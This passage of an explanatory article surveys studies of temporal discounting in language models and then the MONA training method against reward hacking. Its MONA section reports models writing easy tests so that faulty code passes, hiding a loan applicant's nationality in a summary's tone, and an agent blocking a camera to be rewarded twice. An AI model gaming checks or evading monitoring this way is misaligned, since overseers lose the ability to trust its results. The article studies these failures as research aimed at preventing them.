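*EconEvals* (2025) offers models a choice between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. It converts the choices into an annual interest rate and adds a reliability score for how well one rate fits them. A separate test states the interest rate the user wants and checks whether a model can apply a time preference at all, because a mistake in arithmetic could otherwise look like impatience.

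The size of the sums may matter too. In one exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), the model's answer is to take 17 cents rather than wait three more weeks for 20 cents, but to wait rather than take 16. At a constant discount rate, money would keep only 2% to 6% of its value after a year, which is not a plausible estimate of how the model plans.

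*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. An agent that discounts should wait more often when the extra money increases or the delay gets shorter. Most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

The most detailed study is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). On a standard 27-item questionnaire, the language models' hyperbolic discount rate k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in 100 days is worth at least $67 today at the models' rate and about $43 at the human rate. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model more impatient and a larger one oddly patient.

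A second test asked the models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money had to arrive by a deadline of one to five years, so only the first option could meet it. The study's main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the later sum about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models tested, only the strongest chose coherently 95% to 100% of the time, and some smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. For the weaker models, a fitted discount rate may therefore describe only how they answer one questionnaire.

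Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside the main model. Adding a vector to its activations at one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. This intervention is more informative than choices alone, but the researchers call the evidence suggestive. A simple classifier detected the preference best at different layers from those where the vector had the most effect.

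None of these measurements reveals the γ used in training. A model trained with γ = 1 can still give impatient answers about money because it learned from text by impatient people. To apply the line to a language model, a researcher would need to offer it trade-offs between two kinds of outcome, such as money gained and harm avoided, at several delays.

### Changing the horizon instead of inferring it

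An experimenter who controls training can shorten the horizon and see what changes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. That reward can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later.

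In one test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its faulty code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. In another test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, but MONA didn't. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back later rewards were credited. However, these tasks had only two steps.

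A third test varied the horizon over a longer task. An agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. If the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could push in both and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some intermediate horizon it still did the task without blocking the camera.

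MONA also shows why behavior is a poor guide to the training horizon. Suppose a goal worth 1 is ten steps away. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 and no approval reward values the first step toward it at about 0.90. An agent trained with γ = 0 values that step just as highly if it gets an approval reward of 0.90 for taking it. Both set off toward the goal, and an observer would call both patient, although the second agent's foresight comes entirely from its reward.

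For the same reason, a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back. They also point out that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model could still pursue a long-term hack because of something it learned earlier. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks.

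The experiments shortened the horizon for the agent's whole reward. Farquhar and colleagues didn't try a modular version, which would shorten the horizon for one reward at a time and leave the explicit weights alone. That would directly measure how much of a drive's influence comes from its horizon.
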